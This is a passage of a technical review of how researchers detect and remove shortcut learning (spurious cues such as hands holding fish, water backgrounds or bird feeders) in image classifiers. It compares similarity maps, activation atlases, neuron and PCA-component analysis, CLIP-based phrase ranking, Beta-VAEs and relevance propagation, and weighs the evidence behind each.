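To test their assumption, Grossmann and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. They trained a simple network with two fully connected layers. For each class, they calculated the share of images that lie closer to their own class's average position than to any other class's. Classes with a higher share should be easier to classify.

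Across the ten classes, the correlation between this measure of separation and the network's accuracy was 0.85 on the map and 0.91 in the full latent space, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The lower figure for the map is consistent with the loss of information in dimensionality reduction. With only ten classes, though, the usual 95% confidence interval for the map's correlation is wide, from about 0.47 to 0.96.

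The class "shirt" had the lowest accuracy and split into two regions. One overlapped with T-shirts and the other with pullovers, and most of the network's mistakes occurred in these overlaps. A table of errors would have shown which classes the network confuses, but not that there are two kinds of shirt, each confused with a different class.

The researchers then drew 25 random images from each of the two regions. All the shirts in one sample had long sleeves, and all those in the other had short sleeves or none. So the split had a cause that people can see and name, as did the split between dark and light digits that Rauber and colleagues found.

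This is good evidence that overlaps can warn of confusion, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal shortcuts, because nobody had planted a shortcut in the data. Sleeve length is a real property of a shirt, and the researchers didn't change the sleeves in any picture to see whether the answer changed. The correlation is also less surprising than it may seem, since the output layer has to separate the classes using the same feature vectors.

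### 118 photographs of fish

The ImageNet map shows the feature vectors of InceptionV1, a convolutional network from Google. Selecting "organism" brings up a small region away from the other animals. It contains 118 images, most of which show a person holding a fish. They belong to four fish classes: barracouta, tench, coho salmon and sturgeon.

With 50,000 images and 1,000 labels, each class has 50 images, a figure that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) also gives. This makes it possible to work out both ratios:

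| Class | Images in the region | Coverage (of the class's 50 images) | Share (of the region's 118 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracouta | 38 | 76% | 32% |
| Tench | 36 | 72% | 31% |
| Coho | 23 | 46% | 19% |
| Sturgeon | 21 | 42% | 18% |

The coverage figures are high. Photographs of this kind are normal for tench and barracouta because anglers like to pose with these fish, though such photographs may be rare for organisms in general. A classifier that gives weight to hands would do well on them.

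But the shares show that hands can't be the whole explanation. A classifier given only whether an image lies in this region would do best to guess barracouta for all 118 images, and it would be right 32 per cent of the time. That is far better than guessing among 1,000 classes, so the region is very informative, but it isn't enough to identify which of the four fish is in the picture. If InceptionV1 tells tench from barracouta, it must use something else, such as the colour or shape of the fish or the scenery behind it.

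Hands alone probably don't explain the region either, because many other ImageNet photographs show people and lie elsewhere on the map. The common feature of the 118 images seems to be a person together with a fish, and perhaps also the way anglers frame such pictures. The map can't separate these possibilities.

Grossmann and colleagues go further and describe the region as a known shortcut, in which networks identify tench and other "trophy fish" by hands or fingers instead of by the fish itself. They rely on two papers from 2019, but neither quite supports the claim that networks use the hands or fingers instead of the fish.

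### Fingers in BagNet, people detectors in Summit

The more direct evidence comes from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They built a network called BagNet that looks at an image only through small square patches. It computes a feature vector with 2,048 entries for each patch, applies the same output layer to each of them, and averages the results:

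score of class *c* = average over all patches of (class *c*'s score for the patch)

The arrangement of the patches does not affect BagNet's predictions. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was still among its top five predictions for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet images.

The final score is a plain average, so each patch's contribution to it is known exactly. Brendel and Bethge searched the validation images for the patches that gave each class its highest scores. For tench, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. The researchers then looked at the photographs and found that people typically hold the fish up like a trophy.

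Fingers therefore count towards "tench" in BagNet, which is evidence of use in the sense defined earlier. This evidence covers only the highest-scoring patches, seven per category in the published figure, so it doesn't show how many tench photographs BagNet would misclassify without the fingers. BagNet also can't process a whole fish at once, which may make it rely more on small details like fingers.

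BagNet's class scores correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, a standard network, and covering the patches that mattered most to BagNet also lowered the confidence of ordinary networks. Deeper and more accurate networks were less sensitive to this, so other networks may behave differently from BagNet. Brendel and Bethge also warn that two images can have similar latent vectors without sharing any feature that people would recognise, and this applies to any panel of sample images.

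*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is an interactive tool that shows which channels of a network, here InceptionV1, respond to a class. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. For each image of the class, Summit records every channel's strongest response and keeps the few channels with the highest values. It then counts how often each channel is kept across all the images. It also records which channels in one layer contribute most to each channel in the next. Summit uses the ranking algorithm PageRank to select the most important channels and draws them in a diagram that runs from the early layers to the late ones.

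In the early layers of the diagram for tench, Hohman and colleagues found many detectors for fingers, hands and people, and none for fish or water. The first detectors for fish and scales appeared in a middle layer, and these responded to the body of the fish, not to eyes, faces or fins. For comparison, they examined the diagram for lionfish, which have venomous spines and which people rarely hold, and found no people detectors.

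The lionfish comparison makes it unlikely that Summit finds people detectors everywhere. But a channel that detects people will respond to photographs of people whether or not its signal affects the tench score, and the diagram stops at the last group of convolutional layers, before the output weights. So it shows that InceptionV1 encodes people in tench photographs, but it doesn't show whether this affects the score. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network uses people detectors in combination with detectors for brown fish bodies and scales, though they didn't test what happens without the hands. The map places people and fish together, which fits their conclusion better than the claim that the network ignores the fish.

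### Do the hands matter?

Several later papers bear on this question, using different networks and different kinds of test.

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) presents a method that looks for a small change to a picture that makes a classifier assign it to a chosen class. When the chosen class was tench, human fingers and even faces appeared in some of the altered pictures. Fingers therefore raise that classifier's tench score, but this doesn't show whether it needs them to recognise a tench.

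In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) checked the claim from Summit by comparing photographs of tench in different settings. The classifier recognised the tench in all 40 photographs of people holding one, and in 39 of 40 photographs of tench in a net. Accuracy dropped for tench under water. So the classifier hardly needed the hands, at least for tench that had been caught.

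This comparison is less controlled than editing the hands out of a picture, because the photographs differ in other ways too. A fish in a net, like a fish in someone's hands, is out of the water and close to the camera. The classifier might be using that setting as a shortcut, rather than the hands. Or underwater pictures might be murkier and harder to classify. Either way, the result counts against the idea that networks recognise tench by the hands, which someone who saw only the sample images from the map would probably have accepted.

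Plumb and colleagues also developed PlaneSpot, which uses the classifier's confidence in the correct class, information that concept splatters leave out. It automatically groups the images of a class by this confidence and their two coordinates on a two-dimensional map, then ranks the groups by error rate times number of errors. In tests on artificial images with planted faults, it often did better than existing methods, most of which work in more dimensions.

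Such a ranking would probably put underwater tench near the top, but hand-held tench would rank last, since the classifier got all of them right. Shortcuts often give correct answers on the available images, and someone browsing a map can notice a group like this even though the classifier makes no errors on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, kept only the test images with people in them, rather than removing people. They used 16 fish classes from ImageNet, including all four from the map, and rebalanced the classes. If every image shows a person, the presence of a person can't help tell the classes apart, so a classifier that relied on it should get worse.

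They did this for several networks, most of which had learned their feature vectors without class labels. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to give similar vectors to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photograph. CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained an output layer for the fish classes on top of each network and compared the results with those of an ordinary supervised network (one trained with labels).

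| Network | Accuracy, all fish images | Accuracy, only images with people |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| Supervised | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The supervised network, the one most like InceptionV1, lost only 2 percentage points, while BarlowTwins lost 7.5. Part of each drop may not come from a shortcut, because fish photographed with people could be smaller or partly covered. But that would affect all four networks, so the larger losses of SimCLR and BarlowTwins suggest that they rely more on the presence of people. In more than 70 per cent of their errors, they chose one of six classes whose photographs often show people, including barracouta, coho, tench and sturgeon. A classifier that relied on a cue shared by these classes would be expected to make such mistakes.

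The same researchers also examined why two fish photographs get similar feature vectors, which a map does not show. They used BiLRP, a method that breaks the similarity of two vectors down into contributions from pairs of image regions, one region in each photograph. For the networks trained without labels, the similarity came from the people in the pictures and hardly at all from the fish. The researchers published no such analysis for InceptionV1, so any explanation of why its 118 fish images lie together is still a guess.

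Newer models may rely on other parts of the scene. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five models that process both images and text. GPT-4 suggested 32 possible spurious features for each class, and the researchers measured how much better each model did on images with a feature than on images without it. For tench, the feature with the largest gap was reeds in two models and a net, a dock and a fishing rod in the other three. These gaps ranged from 5.3 to 22.0 percentage points. The largest of 32 gaps can be a few points by chance, so the smaller ones mean little. The method also can't find a feature that GPT-4 didn't suggest. Still, all of these features are things one would expect around an angler, which again suggests that models rely on the fishing scene as a whole and not only on the hands.

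### Four people try the tool

The abstract of *Concept splatters* states that users "could effectively discover spurious learning strategies". The evidence is a study with four people, whose sessions lasted 45 minutes on average.

| Participant | Background | Knowledge of machine learning | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS | PhD student in data science | Solid | ImageNet |
| SC | Science communicator | Basic | ImageNet |
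| MM | Senior researcher in multimedia retrieval | Deep | ImageNet |
| PS | Postdoctoral plant scientist | None in particular | Flowers |

Three of the sessions were remote because of the pandemic. The researchers used the Embedding Projector to explain similarity maps and demonstrated their own tool on Fashion-MNIST. The participants then explored their images freely while thinking aloud. The researchers transcribed the recordings and sorted the comments by theme.

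SC noticed a small isolated region and saw that it consisted of fish in people's hands. This is the only finding in the study that the paper identifies as a spurious learning strategy. The two 2019 papers had already described it, one of them for the same network.

Most of the other findings concerned overlaps between categories. SC noticed that whales, sea lions and megaliths lie close together and attributed this to similar textures. DS found that the network placed pianos, marimbas and accordions near each other. MM looked at the overlap between cats and dogs and found mislabelled images. He also learned that ImageNet contains far more dogs than he had realised. The participants rarely discussed categories that split into large parts, although this is the pattern the paper links to spurious correlations.

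PS came closest to suggesting another shortcut. The network behind the flower map had learned its feature vectors from ImageNet, which includes only one of the map's 17 flower classes. PS saw buttercups overlapping with cowslips and speculated that the network relied too much on colour and camera angle and too little on how the flowers are arranged on the stem. Nobody tested this idea, though doing so would be useful.

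In the study's favour, SC had only basic knowledge of machine learning, yet he picked out 118 of 50,000 images without anyone telling him what to look for. A published case is also a reasonable first test, since a tool that missed a well-known shortcut would not be much use. SC said that the tool reveals possible confusions he would never have thought of, such as the resemblance between some fish and airplanes.

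But one participant finding one known case is weak support for the word "effectively", and for the plural "strategies". Nobody knows how many shortcuts InceptionV1 has, so we can't tell how many the participants missed. The study didn't compare the tool with another one, or with browsing the photographs of each class. Browsing might have revealed the hands just as quickly, since most of the tench photographs that Hohman and colleagues looked through show a person holding the fish. The session also produced no evidence that the network uses the hands.

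Grossmann and colleagues describe the study as qualitative, and it gives a fair picture of how people use the tool. They call for controlled user studies of the tool's separate parts (the grouping by category, the sample images and the ways of selecting regions). Measuring how reliably people find shortcuts would take larger studies, with networks whose shortcuts the researchers know in advance.

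## Finding the features that raise a class score

Fruit classifiers A and B differ only in their output weights, so a similarity map looks the same for both. We can use the weights to calculate how much each entry of the feature vector adds to a class score. For an apple on a blue tray, roundness adds 1.8 points to A's apple score and blueness adds nothing. In B, roundness adds 0.9 points and blueness adds 3.

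In a real network the entries have no such names. Researchers therefore use this calculation to find the entries, or combinations of entries, that raise a score, and then look at pictures to work out what those entries or combinations respond to.

### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped InceptionV1, the network behind the fish region in *Concept splatters*. They ran a million random ImageNet training images through the network and took the vector that a chosen layer computed at one random position in each image. They arranged these vectors into a map with UMAP, so each point represents one position in an image rather than a whole image. They then laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell.

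To show what a cell's average vector stands for, a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until the network's vector for that image points in nearly the same direction as the average. The resulting atlas is a grid of synthetic pictures that look like fur, water, printed text or fruit.

Each cell also carries the name of the class it supports most. For a vector *h*, the calculation is

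attribution to class *c* = sum of *h*ⱼ × (rate at which the score of *c* rises as *h*ⱼ increases) over all entries *j*

and the cell gets the average over its vectors. In the last layer before the output, the rate is proportional to the output weight, so the calculation works as it does for the fruit. In earlier layers the rate differs from image to image and the attribution is only an estimate. Carter and colleagues warn that the class names in early layers can be somewhat chaotic.

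In the atlas of a middle layer, the cells that look like lakes and oceans raise the scores for sea animals such as starfish and stingrays, although their pictures contain no animals. Cells that look like people raise the scores for things that people use or wear, such as hammers, flutes and bow ties. Water isn't part of a starfish, so a spurious cue appears to contribute to the score. *UNBOX* (2026), a later paper, used generated images to examine another network, ResNet50. It similarly reports that water, waves or marine animals, rather than the snorkel itself, often trigger the class "snorkel".

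### Noodles and baseballs

Carter and colleagues also made maps that compare two similar classes. These maps show only vectors that contribute strongly to the two classes, and a vector's horizontal position shows which class it contributes to more. On the map for "frying pan" and "wok", something that resembled noodles appeared on the wok side. On the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark side had a detector that contributes mostly to the class "baseball".

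The researchers tested these observations by pasting small pictures into photographs. A small baseball in a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top prediction to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Noodles had a weaker effect on a photograph of a frying pan. The researchers then tried ten patches per comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about two in five photographs, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each one. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the pictures didn't work merely by covering part of the object. OpenAI, where two of the five researchers worked, reports success rates of 45 per cent for the noodles and up to 93 per cent for other patches.

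These experiments show that InceptionV1 responds to the patches, but only the noodles look like a shortcut. Photographs of sharks don't usually contain baseballs, and the network apparently uses one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark, because they look alike. Noodles do go with woks, but Carter and colleagues only suspect that the training set has more noodles in woks than in frying pans. Counting the training photographs that show noodles in each kind of pan would settle the question.

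The researchers picked their examples by hand and tested one network. They note that many comparisons yield no such patch, and that a more systematic search would probably find better ones. An atlas also has limits of its own:

- It shows only what occurs in the sampled images.
- A path across it, for example from water through beach to rocky cliffs, exists only on the flat map. Nobody knows what the same path does in the full latent space.
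- The UMAP settings and the size of the grid cells affect the result, and the wrong cell size can hide a feature in the averages.
- Atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare.

Averaging could easily hide small cues. If a watermark appears in 1 per cent of the images and covers 1 per cent of the positions in each of them, only about 100 of the million vectors would come from the watermark.

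### Judging one neuron at a time

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, took a more systematic approach. For each class, they calculated how much every neuron in the last hidden layer contributed to the score on average:

importance of neuron *j* for class *c* = average value of *h*ⱼ × weight of *h*ⱼ for class *c*

The average covers the training images that the network assigned to the class. The researchers kept the five most important neurons per class and asked people what each one responded to.

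Singla and Feizi used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, a network trained to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the pixels to mislead it as much as possible. Neurons in such networks more often respond to things people can recognise. For each neuron, five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at the five images that activated it most strongly, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to activate it even more. If most of the workers thought the neuron responded to a separate object or to the background, Singla and Feizi counted it as spurious.

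The workers judged 1,160 neurons for 232 classes and found 160 spurious ones, spread over 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five neurons were spurious. The fourth and fifth neurons were spurious more often than the first ones, so looking at only five probably misses some cues. The researchers chose the 232 classes because several models had done especially well or badly on them, so the classes aren't a random sample.

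Singla and Feizi then tested an ordinary ResNet-50. They used the heatmaps to locate each cue in 65 images and added mild random noise there. Noise on the fingers lowered accuracy for "band aid" by 42 percentage points, and noise on the other keys lowered it for "space bar" by 46. For "drake" (a male duck), normal accuracy was 95.4 per cent. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered it by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. *UNBOX* also supports the "space bar" finding, reporting that typing scenes trigger the class whether or not the key is visible.

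In each of four ordinary networks, noise on the cues lowered accuracy about as much as noise on the objects, on average across the classes. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between cues and objects. They acknowledge that their method may miss properties that aren't in any particular part of the image, because heatmaps can't show them.

### Neural PCA components

A cue can also be spread over several neurons, or share a neuron with another feature. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) point out that a ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer for 1,000 classes. In Singla and Feizi's data, the same neuron can therefore count as spurious for one class and as part of the object for another. Neuhaus and colleagues look for combinations of neurons instead.

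They first multiply each entry of the feature vector by its weight for the class:

*g* = (*w*₁*h*₁, *w*₂*h*₂, …, *w*ₙ*h*ₙ)

The class score is the sum of these entries plus the constant *b*. They then run PCA on the weighted vectors of all the training images in that class. If *a*ₗ is the direction of component *l* and *m* is the average weighted vector, the component's contribution to the score is

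αₗ = (sum of the entries of *a*ₗ) × (*a*ₗ · (*g* − *m*))

and the score splits up exactly:

class score = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ + (sum of the entries of *m*) + *b*

Weighting the features distinguishes the two fruit classifiers, whereas ordinary PCA on the feature vectors would give the same result for both. Suppose every apple has a roundness of 0.9. In classifier B, the weighted vector is (0.9, 3) for an apple on a blue tray and (0.9, 0) for one on a white tray, so the only component is the tray. With 95 per cent of apples on blue trays, the average vector is (0.9, 2.85), and the tray component adds 0.15 to the score for blue trays and −2.85 for white ones. Adding these to the fixed part of the score, 0.9 + 2.85 − 2 = 1.75, gives the same totals as before, 1.9 and −1.1. In classifier A, the weighted tray entry is always zero, so no tray component appears.

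For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance in another adversarially robust ResNet-50. For each component, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximize α. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine learning researcher then looked at each generated image, the five training images with the highest α, and attribution maps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the attribution maps mostly highlighted it.

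This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious components in 230 classes. One component for "hummingbird" shows bird feeders. A feeder is visible in 15 per cent of the hummingbird training images, and another 15 per cent show part of one.

To compare the two approaches directly, Neuhaus and colleagues also applied theirs to the network that Singla and Feizi had used. The five most important neurons for "hummingbird" responded to similar groups of images, and none of them revealed the feeder. The top five PCA components covered more varied groups, including one that revealed the feeder. PCA tends to produce more varied groups because its directions are at right angles to each other. The neuron method, which Singla and Feizi later extended to more classes, found more spurious features overall (630 in 357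 classes), but its criteria are looser because it doesn't require the cue to be strong enough to produce the class by itself.

### Graffiti without a freight car

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. To test this on real photographs, they sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by the α of a spurious component and looked through the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept the pictures without the object that three ordinary networks also assigned to the class.

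For "freight car", the search found 179 photographs, with graffiti as the cue. The networks also classified photographs of eucalyptus and other plants as "koala" when no koala was present. For "hummingbird", the search found 77 photographs, many of them of red flowers, so the researchers also searched Flickr for feeders. Some of the feeder photographs showed bees, and the networks classified these as "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

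These photographs show that the cue alone can be enough for a network to predict the class. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers kept only photographs that the networks got wrong. A network might fail this test and pass the noise test in *Salient ImageNet*, or the reverse, because adding noise to a cue shows whether the network needs the cue when the object is present, whereas a photograph of the cue alone shows whether it needs the object.

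The researchers turned the photographs into a benchmark called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. Two people confirmed that every photograph shows the cue and not the object. A network's result for a class is how often it gives a random test image of the real object a higher probability for that class than a random photograph of the cue alone. A result of 1 means the network always ranks the object higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives averages over the 100 classes and includes SpuFix, a repair method that Neuhaus and colleagues propose.

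| Network | Training data | Original | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then the 1,000 classes | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G CLIP | Other large image collections | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The larger ImageNet has about 21,000 classes, including classes for some of the cues, such as bird feeders and flags. Training on it first raised ConvNeXt-L's result from 0.803 to 0.910, probably because a network that has learned "bird feeder" as a separate class is less likely to classify feeders as hummingbirds. Some classes remained a problem, especially "flagpole" and "bookshop".

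The robust ResNet-50's low result partly reflects how the photographs were selected. A photograph entered the benchmark only if at least two of four particular networks got it wrong, and the robust ResNet-50 was one of the four. The comparison between the two versions of ConvNeXt-L is fairer, because neither was among the four.

### Removing a component from the score

SpuFix needs no retraining. It subtracts the contribution of each spurious component from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

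repaired score = class score − sum of max(αₗ, 0) over the spurious components *l*

To repair a different network, the researchers look for the direction along which its weighted vectors vary most closely with α across the class's training images. They then remove the positive part of each vector's component along that direction.

For the robust network, accuracy on the normal ImageNet test fell from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of this loss a good sign, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often outside the cropped test image, so the network could only have been right by using the cue. In the ordinary networks, which weren't trained to be adversarially robust, accuracy changed by 0.1 points at most. The robust network's large gain on Spurious ImageNet is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the benchmark photographs for their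 high α, the quantity that SpuFix subtracts. The smaller gains of the ordinary networks are probably a better guide to how well SpuFix works.

SpuFix also works better for cues that are rare in a class. In the fruit example, 95 per cent of apples were on blue trays, so nearly all of the tray's effect is in the fixed part of the score. SpuFix would subtract only 0.15 of the tray's 3 points, and classifier B would still mistake a pear on a blue tray for an apple. If only 15 per cent of the apples had been on blue trays, with the same weights, SpuFix would subtract 2.55 points. Neuhaus and colleagues were mainly looking for rare cues, like the bird feeder.

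### Spurious neurons in two kinds of network

A network's design may affect how neatly it separates a cue from the object. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer, on two datasets. In the Waterbirds training set, 95 per cent of the water birds are on water backgrounds and 95 per cent of the land birds are on land. In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do.

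Le and colleagues measured each neuron in the last hidden layer with a neuron spurious score. It is the share of the neuron's heatmap, after removing the weak parts, that falls on the cue:

spurious score = average over images of (highlighted area on the cue / total highlighted area)

On ISIC, scores in ResNet18, a convolutional network, ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons clearly responded to the coloured patch and others to the skin lesion, while neurons with scores in the middle of the range switched between the two. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the average score was only 0.23, and the researchers found no clear set of neurons for the patch.

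The low scores don't mean that the transformer ignored the patch, since its accuracy in its worst group was 16 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for ResNet18. For ResNet18, the worst group was malignant lesions with a patch pasted into the photograph. In the transformer's t-SNE map, images with the same cue were mixed together across the two classes, while ResNet18's map kept the classes apart and grouped images by cue within each. The maps differed in the same way on Waterbirds, but there the transformer did better in its worst group, with 65 per cent against 46 for ResNet18. So the look of the map didn't predict which network the cue would mislead more.

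Le and colleagues then tried several ways of making ResNet18 rely less on the patch:

| Change to ResNet18 | Worst-group accuracy on ISIC | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| Switch off neurons with scores above 0.7 | 40% | – |
| Retrain only the output layer, on balanced data | 71% | 0.39 |
| Remove connections throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

Switching off the neurons that respond most clearly to the patch hardly helped, but retraining the output layer nearly doubled the worst-group accuracy. The retraining doesn't change the feature vectors, so a map of them would look the same before and after. Fruit classifiers A and B differ in the same way as this real network before and after retraining.

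The cue and the object can also share parts of a network. When the researchers removed the connections that seemed to encode the patch, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57 to about 49 per cent. The spurious score can't find new cues, because someone must already know the cue and mark where it is in each image. The score also depends only on location. One neuron seemed to respond to the patch's edge but got a low score because its heatmap missed the patch.

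Another way to deal with mixed neurons is to break them up. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a small network to rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The images that activated the original neurons most strongly had no single theme, but some of the new features picked out land or water backgrounds, or blond hair. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits part of CLIP's weights into 4,096 directions, too many for a person to inspect, so a language model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each direction relates to backgrounds or locations. The researchers removed every direction that scored 3 or more.

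### Cues in words

CLIP places images and text in the same latent space, so one can describe a cue without looking at pictures. A class's output weights form a vector in this space, which one can compare with the vector of a phrase such as "firemen". *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison in a method called BEE.

They put an output layer on top of CLIP and set each class's starting weights to the vector of the class name. During training, the weights drift away from the name towards whatever else helps to predict the class. To find out where they have gone, one program writes captions for the training images and another extracts key phrases from them. A language model then removes phrases that relate to any of the classes. BEE ranks the remaining phrases for each class *k*:

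score of a phrase = *w*ₖ · *v* − (smallest value of *w* · *v* for any class)

Here *v* is the phrase's vector and *w*ₖ contains the class's weights after training. A phrase scores high if it is close to this class but far from at least one other. BEE reports the phrases ranked above the point where the scores level out.

For "fire truck", one of these phrases was "firemen". The researchers tested three such cues with an image generator. For each cue, they made 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same kind of animal with the cue. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the descriptions.

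| Animal | Added cue | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Wrong class predicted with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The drop in correct answers is weak evidence by itself, since anything large placed next to the animal could distract the network. The wrong answers are stronger evidence, because the share of "fire truck" answers rose from 0 to 93.4 per cent in pictures without a fire truck, which a general distraction wouldn't explain. The lobster result is less clear, because in about half of the pictures with shrimp the network's answer was neither the dog nor the lobster. Other networks made similar mistakes to varying degrees. With firemen in the picture, a ResNet-50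 recognised 30.1 per cent of the peafowl and a transformer called Swin-B recognised 81.5 per cent.

Unlike a similarity map, BEE can reveal a shortcut even when the data contain no exceptions to it. If every apple were on a blue tray, for example, the apple weights could still drift towards "blue tray". Păduraru and colleagues tested this by removing all exceptions from the Waterbirds training set. They then trained the output layer with a penalty if some classes' weights were closer than others' to one of BEE's phrases. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2 to 57.9 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent with random phrases. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender, it rose only from 9.6 to 10.4 per cent.

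BEE can report only cues that appear in the captions, and a caption is unlikely to mention a faint watermark or a metal token on an X-ray. Training also may not have caused the drift towards a given phrase, because the score uses the final weights, and CLIP probably placed "firemen" near "fire truck" before anyone trained the output layer. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the dataset's influence from CLIP's, but they mainly blame the dataset, because networks trained without CLIP made the same mistakes.

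### Varying one property at a time

Heatmaps can't show cues that affect the whole image, such as how far away the camera was. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) uses a Beta-VAE to look for such cues. The model's encoder compresses each image into 10 or 32 numbers, and its decoder redraws the image from them. Training encourages each number to stand for a separate property, such as brightness or shape.

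The researchers first look for numbers that correlate with the class labels. They measure how far apart each number's distributions are in different classes, and they train a linear classifier on all the numbers to see which get large weights. They then take an image, vary one of the top-ranked numbers from its lowest to its highest value while keeping the others fixed, and use the decoder to turn each version into an image. A person looks at the series and decides whether the property that changes belongs to the concept.

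On a dataset of lemon photographs, one number controlled the zoom. Close-ups tended to be labeled "bad quality" and distant shots "good quality", a shortcut that Müller and colleagues believe nobody had reported before. On chest X-rays, one number corresponded to the patient's position, which was correlated with the COVID-19 label. The method also found the backgrounds in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA. In all six datasets they tried, the number for the spurious property ranked in the top three on both measures. For comparison, they drew heatmaps for an ordinary classifier trained on CelebA. The heatmaps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, but did not indicate gender.

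But a Beta-VAE is a separate model of the data, so it can show that zoom correlates with the label in the lemon photographs, but not whether a particular lemon classifier encodes or uses the zoom. The numbers also don't always separate properties cleanly. In the X-ray series, the appearance of the lungs changed along with the patient's position. Müller and colleagues cite a proof that no method can learn to separate such properties without labels unless it makes assumptions about the data and the model.

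*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) presents Detect, a method that changes one feature of an image generator at a time to find which ones the tested classifier is sensitive to. A similar method could show whether a classifier's answer for the lemons changes with the zoom.

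## Grouping images by the explanation of their prediction

A classifier can give two images of the same class high scores for different reasons. One horse photograph might score highly because of the animal and another because of a copyright notice in the corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in 2019 to find such differences. SpRAy computes an attribution map for every image, a heatmap that estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction, and then groups these maps instead of the feature vectors.

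### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The attribution maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a class score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the units that produced it. A unit's share is called its relevance. Unit *i* receives relevance from every unit *j* that it feeds:

Rᵢ = sum of Rⱼ × (zᵢⱼ / sum of zₖⱼ over every unit *k* that feeds *j*) over all units *j*

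Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit *i* contributed to unit *j*, usually the output of unit *i* times the connecting weight. The calculation continues until it reaches the pixels. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the class score.

Classifier B gives the apple on a blue tray an apple score of 1.9, with contributions of 0.9 from roundness and 3 from blueness. LRP splits the 1.9 in the same proportion, giving roundness about 0.44 and blueness about 1.46. It then passes the 1.46 on to the pixels that made the blueness entry high, so the tray is highlighted in the heatmap. In classifier A, blueness has a weight of zero, so the tray gets no relevance. The two classifiers have identical feature vectors but different attribution maps, which is the main reason for grouping the maps.

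The formula has several versions because the simple one becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel out. For their neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version that treats positive and negative contributions separately. For an older type of classifier, they had to spread some of the relevance evenly over whole patches of the image, which made its heatmaps coarser. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses three versions in different layers of the same network. It also cites work showing that someone can manipulate a network so that its attribution maps show almost anything while its predictions stay the same. An attribution map is therefore an estimate of what the network uses, and an intervention test is still needed to confirm it.

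### From heatmaps to groups

SpRAy usually analyses one class at a time. It first shrinks all the attribution maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell. They got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

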